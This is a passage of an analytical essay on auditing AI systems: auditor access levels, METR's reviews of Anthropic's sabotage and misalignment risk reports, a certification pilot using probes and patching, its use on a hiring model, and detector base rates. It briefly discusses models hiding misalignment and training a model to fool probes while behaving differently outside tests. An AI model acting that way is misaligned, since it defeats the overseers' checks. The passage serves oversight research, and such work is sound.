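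| Access | What the auditor receives | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Swap names or remove a gap and compare scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | Train a probe for employment gaps |
| White-box | Full use of the weights | Patch, steer or retrain the model, and compare it with randomised copies |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, internal test results | Find out which version ranked the bookkeeper |

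Documents can accompany any of the other levels. The auditor can have white-box access without a copy of the weights, since the developer can run her experiments on its own machines and send her the results. If the hiring software's vendor rents its language model from another company, the auditor will also need that company's agreement.

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they estimated the access needed to produce the accepted evidence and compared it with the most that outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, routinely get under voluntary agreements. They rated each one green if evaluators already had enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators did not have the necessary access at any scale.

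Three of the 21 were rated red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Sixteen were amber, and a UN resolution got no rating. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was partly green, because it deals mostly with properties that can be measured from outputs, such as bias.

These ratings partly restate the argument they are meant to support. Under SB 53, developers' own tests and documents count as evidence, and evaluators can often examine them, so by the stated rule SB 53 should not be red. Seth and Sankarapu rate it red because such evidence can't show that a model lacks a hidden aim. But SB 53 requires developers to assess and disclose risks, which is much less demanding than proving that a model has no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the 21 instruments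 against the primary legal text, and those four did not include the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Their survey of evaluators is more convincing. It covers four organisations that test frontier models before release, all of which publish mainly behavioural results. The AI Security Institute has had deeper access to some models, but its reports on them do not usually include internal tests that others could repeat.

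### The terms of outside review

Evaluators also depend on the company's terms. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026. Its reviews covered risks such as sabotage and automated research rather than decisions about individuals, but an auditor of hiring software would face similar questions about access and publication.

In March, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered both the argument and the redactions in the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion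 because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but the company's report alone would not have given readers good grounds for believing it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None had the right to approve the text, but each could redact its own non-public information. Until a company approved the release of that information, it could also leave the project without public notice. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the project and which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant.

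Other reviews gave Anthropic more control. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it worked unpaid, had ten business days to test the model, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary. For an October review of a different risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had to rely entirely on the company's internal report.

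The terms then improved when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

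For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It could also state, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. But readers could not check how METR reached its conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's comment that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

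Ethical verification requires evidence that another party can examine. METR examined the evidence for Anthropic's claims, but no outsider could examine the evidence for METR's own claims. One remedy would be to show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether she agreed with METR.

An evaluator's independence also depends on its finances. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Companies that METR has assessed give it access and tokens (usage of their models), which it uses in its research and engineering. A displeased company could withdraw this support, although it is not payment for a verdict.

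### A pilot for certifying one claim

Seth and Sankarapu propose to add internal evidence to these voluntary arrangements through a small pilot. Their running example is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The pilot has six parts:

1. The developer makes a decidable claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C". The verifier must be able to determine, on test cases she controls, whether the model did X.
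2. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three lines of internal evidence. A probe has to recognise from the activations when a prompt asks for such help. A patching experiment has to identify components that the refusals depend on. A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The before-and-after difference must be positive. The two sides can agree on stricter thresholds but not on weaker ones.
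4. The verifier repeats the analysis in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the weights and training data hidden from her.
5. Both sides accept a limit on computing, such as one day on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. This stops the verifier from running tests until something fails.
6. The verifier publishes the result whether or not she could reproduce the evidence.

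Publishing regardless of the result is the biggest improvement on METR's earlier terms, which let companies withdraw silently or veto a review. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand also makes it harder for a vendor to pick whichever measure looks best.

However, the patching threshold is weak. Suppose the refusal rate averages 98 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points between sets of test prompts. To meet the threshold, disabling the chosen components has to lower the rate by only 3 points, to 95 per cent, so the model would still refuse almost every request without them. A threshold for the share of refusals that depend on the components would be more informative.

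The fourth part is also limited because the verifier follows the developer's published code. Her own test cases partly make up for this, but she should also be free to choose her own comparison prompts.

Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now in secure environments for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching is not currently feasible for models above about 400 billion parameters. Developers may also be reluctant to give anyone access to the model as it was before safety training. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could attach a certificate from a 72-hour audit to its filing under Article 55.

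### Applying the pilot to the job-application model

A vendor can make the requirement that an applicant's sex must not affect her score testable by stating it as a measurable claim. It could claim that, for bookkeeping jobs and with the employer's current prompt, changing a man's name to a woman's moves the score by less than 0.1 in at least 99 per cent of applications. The claim has to specify the prompt because rewording the company description in it can change how much the score moves.

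The three lines of internal evidence are poorly suited to this claim because they are meant to show that a mechanism exists and works. A probe that identifies an applicant's sex with an AUROC of 0.99 shows that the model has the information, which the rule allows. Patching the direction for sex should change the score as little as possible, so the auditor needs an upper limit on the effect instead of a lower one. It hardly matters when the model learned to represent sex, which it almost certainly did from ordinary text. A paired test is a more direct way to check the claim.

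The pilot is better suited to a claim about the model's grounds. Suppose the vendor claims that its model lowers scores for employment gaps because it treats them as a sign of lost practice, not illness. A simple paired test can't distinguish these grounds, but the vendor could supply a probe for each concept, tested on applications that contain only one of them. Suppose the gap lowers the bookkeeper's score by 0.9. The auditor replaces the lost-practice component with its value from an application without a gap, and the score rises by 0.8, or 89 per cent of the penalty. Replacing the illness component in the same way raises the score by 0.05, or 6 per cent. If the thresholds were at least 80 per cent for lost practice and at most 10 per cent for illness, the claim would pass on this application. The auditor would then repeat the test on many others.

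The auditor could also use the third line of evidence, comparing the vendor's model with the general model it started from to see whether training for hiring had introduced or strengthened the penalty.

The employer's actual rule, that caring for a relative must not count against anyone, is harder to check because it is ambiguous. It could mean that an applicant who spent eighteen months as a carer should score the same as one who never stopped working, or that she should score no worse than someone with an equally long gap for another reason. A model that penalises all gaps equally would fail on the first reading and pass on the second. Once the employer chooses a reading, the auditor can test for it, but the certificate will cover only that reading.

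If the employer wants a certificate that the model "treats carers fairly", someone has to label test cases as fair or unfair. Suppose five reviewers judge 1,000 rankings and disagree about 200 of them. The auditor can test the model on the other 800, but the certificate would then not cover the disputed cases, which are probably the most likely to lead to complaints.

Safety claims have a similar problem. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

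*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, puts the definition of the property first. Its eight requirements divide the work between different people. Experts in the field, such as doctors or lawyers, define what the model must do. Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them. The explanations then have to be translated into the experts' terms, with an estimate of coverage. If someone corrects the model, the auditors must verify that the correction lasts and look for side effects.

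The pilot does not require an estimate of coverage or include a procedure for corrections, though both matter in hiring. For instance, the edit that reduced bias in Gemma-3 12B also raised the model's acceptance rate by 13.5 percentage points.

According to the ICML paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't automatically find the relevant circuits in large models, and they can't faithfully translate explanations into a field's own concepts while measuring coverage. To meet the second of these, the bookkeeper's employer would need to be able to report that "lost practice" accurately names what the auditor patched, and that this explanation accounts for, say, 70 per cent of the penalties for gaps.

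### When bad decisions are rare

An employer may also want a detector that checks every decision as the model makes it. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is bad, and the detector catches 95 per cent of bad decisions with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Most alarms would be false, as with probes for rare deception. Among 100,000 decisions, the detector would flag 1,094, but only 95 of those (8.7 per cent) would be bad. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

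Such a detector can't justify reversing a decision by itself, but it could save reviewers a lot of work. If a review takes 20 minutes, checking all the alarms takes about 365 hours, or just under four hours for each bad decision found, compared with about 333 hours for each if reviewers chose decisions at random. The detector would miss the other five bad decisions.

The pilot's threshold for probes does not guarantee even this performance. If the scores of good and bad decisions follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only 50 per cent of bad decisions at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Among 100 bad decisions and 99,900 good ones, it would raise 50 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Real probes can do worse. The detector of falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught under a fifth of cases at that false-positive rate. A certificate should therefore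 state the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate and how common bad decisions are likely to be.

An auditor might try to use the alarms to estimate how many decisions are bad overall. If the error rates are known exactly, the arithmetic works:

share of bad decisions = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

= (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.1%

But if the false-positive rate in real use is 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the detector flags about 1,194 decisions, and the same formula gives 0.2 per cent, double the earlier estimate. Careful human review of a random sample would be a safer basis for a certified rate, although the sample would need to be large.

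### Could weak internal evidence look too strong?

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence may be fragile too, and that an official certificate could make it look more rigorous than it is. A probe can give the same result every time without detecting anything the model uses. People who distrust a vendor's test results might be more impressed by a report on circuits, even if they were less able to judge it.

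They reply that no single line of evidence is conclusive. A probe, a patching experiment and a before-and-after comparison have different weaknesses, so agreement between them should count for more than any one result.

How much three lines of evidence add to one depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each line would support a false claim 20 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, all three would support it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one shared flaw caused all the errors, the figure would stay at 20 per cent. The pilot's three lines are unlikely to be fully independent, since the before-and-after comparison may use the same direction as the probe. All three may also rely on prompts with the same confusion built in, as when lie detectors turned out to respond to whether a model was following instructions. Using different prompts and teams for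 the three lines would help reduce shared errors.

A developer could also train the model to produce the expected evidence. Seth and Sankarapu warn that this training might create a representation that a probe can easily read but that has little effect on the model's decisions in real use. The patching test should catch the simplest version of this, but it might not catch a model that behaves differently outside the test.

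Their second reply is more persuasive. If the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims, not to accept weaker evidence. They would also revise their position if such pilots did no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from ones that hide their misalignment. That is a real possibility, since the three best tools for finding planted behaviours in 56 models used only the models' outputs.

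### What the rejected applicant gains

Even a sound certificate may not help the bookkeeper much. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate three purposes of explanation. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all, given its effects on everyone. Recourse tells a person what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestability means giving a person enough information to demand that the organisation revoke a decision it has already made.

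A certificate helps justify a decision by assuring non-experts that experts have produced evidence for it. But an applicant who wants to contest a decision has to find the error herself, usually without any expertise. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a person intervene, but that right is hard to use without knowing what went wrong.

Companies could give applicants counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. The bookkeeper might learn that she would have ranked 30th without the eighteen-month gap. She can't undo the gap, so the explanation gives her no recourse, but it does identify a ground she could challenge. She would still have to argue that using it was improper.

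Such an explanation can also miss an error. Suppose the software misread her twelve years of experience as two. The explanation might correctly state that an extra diploma would have put her in the top 40, and she would never learn about the misreading. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. The information people need is often too complex for such an explanation, or of a kind it can't provide.

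They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own changes. The bookkeeper could enter her years of experience in a different format, or add that she had been caring for her father. If the sentence about her father moved her to 35th place, she could complain that the form had no space for this information. If a sentence about her good health had the same effect, she might suspect that the model had treated the gap as a sign of illness. She would also need to try a neutral sentence, because adding almost any text can change a model's answer.

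Mechanistic evidence could help her, although she could not collect it herself. An expert with access to the model could patch its representation of illness as it processes her application and see whether the penalty shrank. The vendor might object that this would expose trade secrets. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company can't simply withhold protected information on that ground, so a court might be able to examine the expert's results without making the vendor publish its weights.
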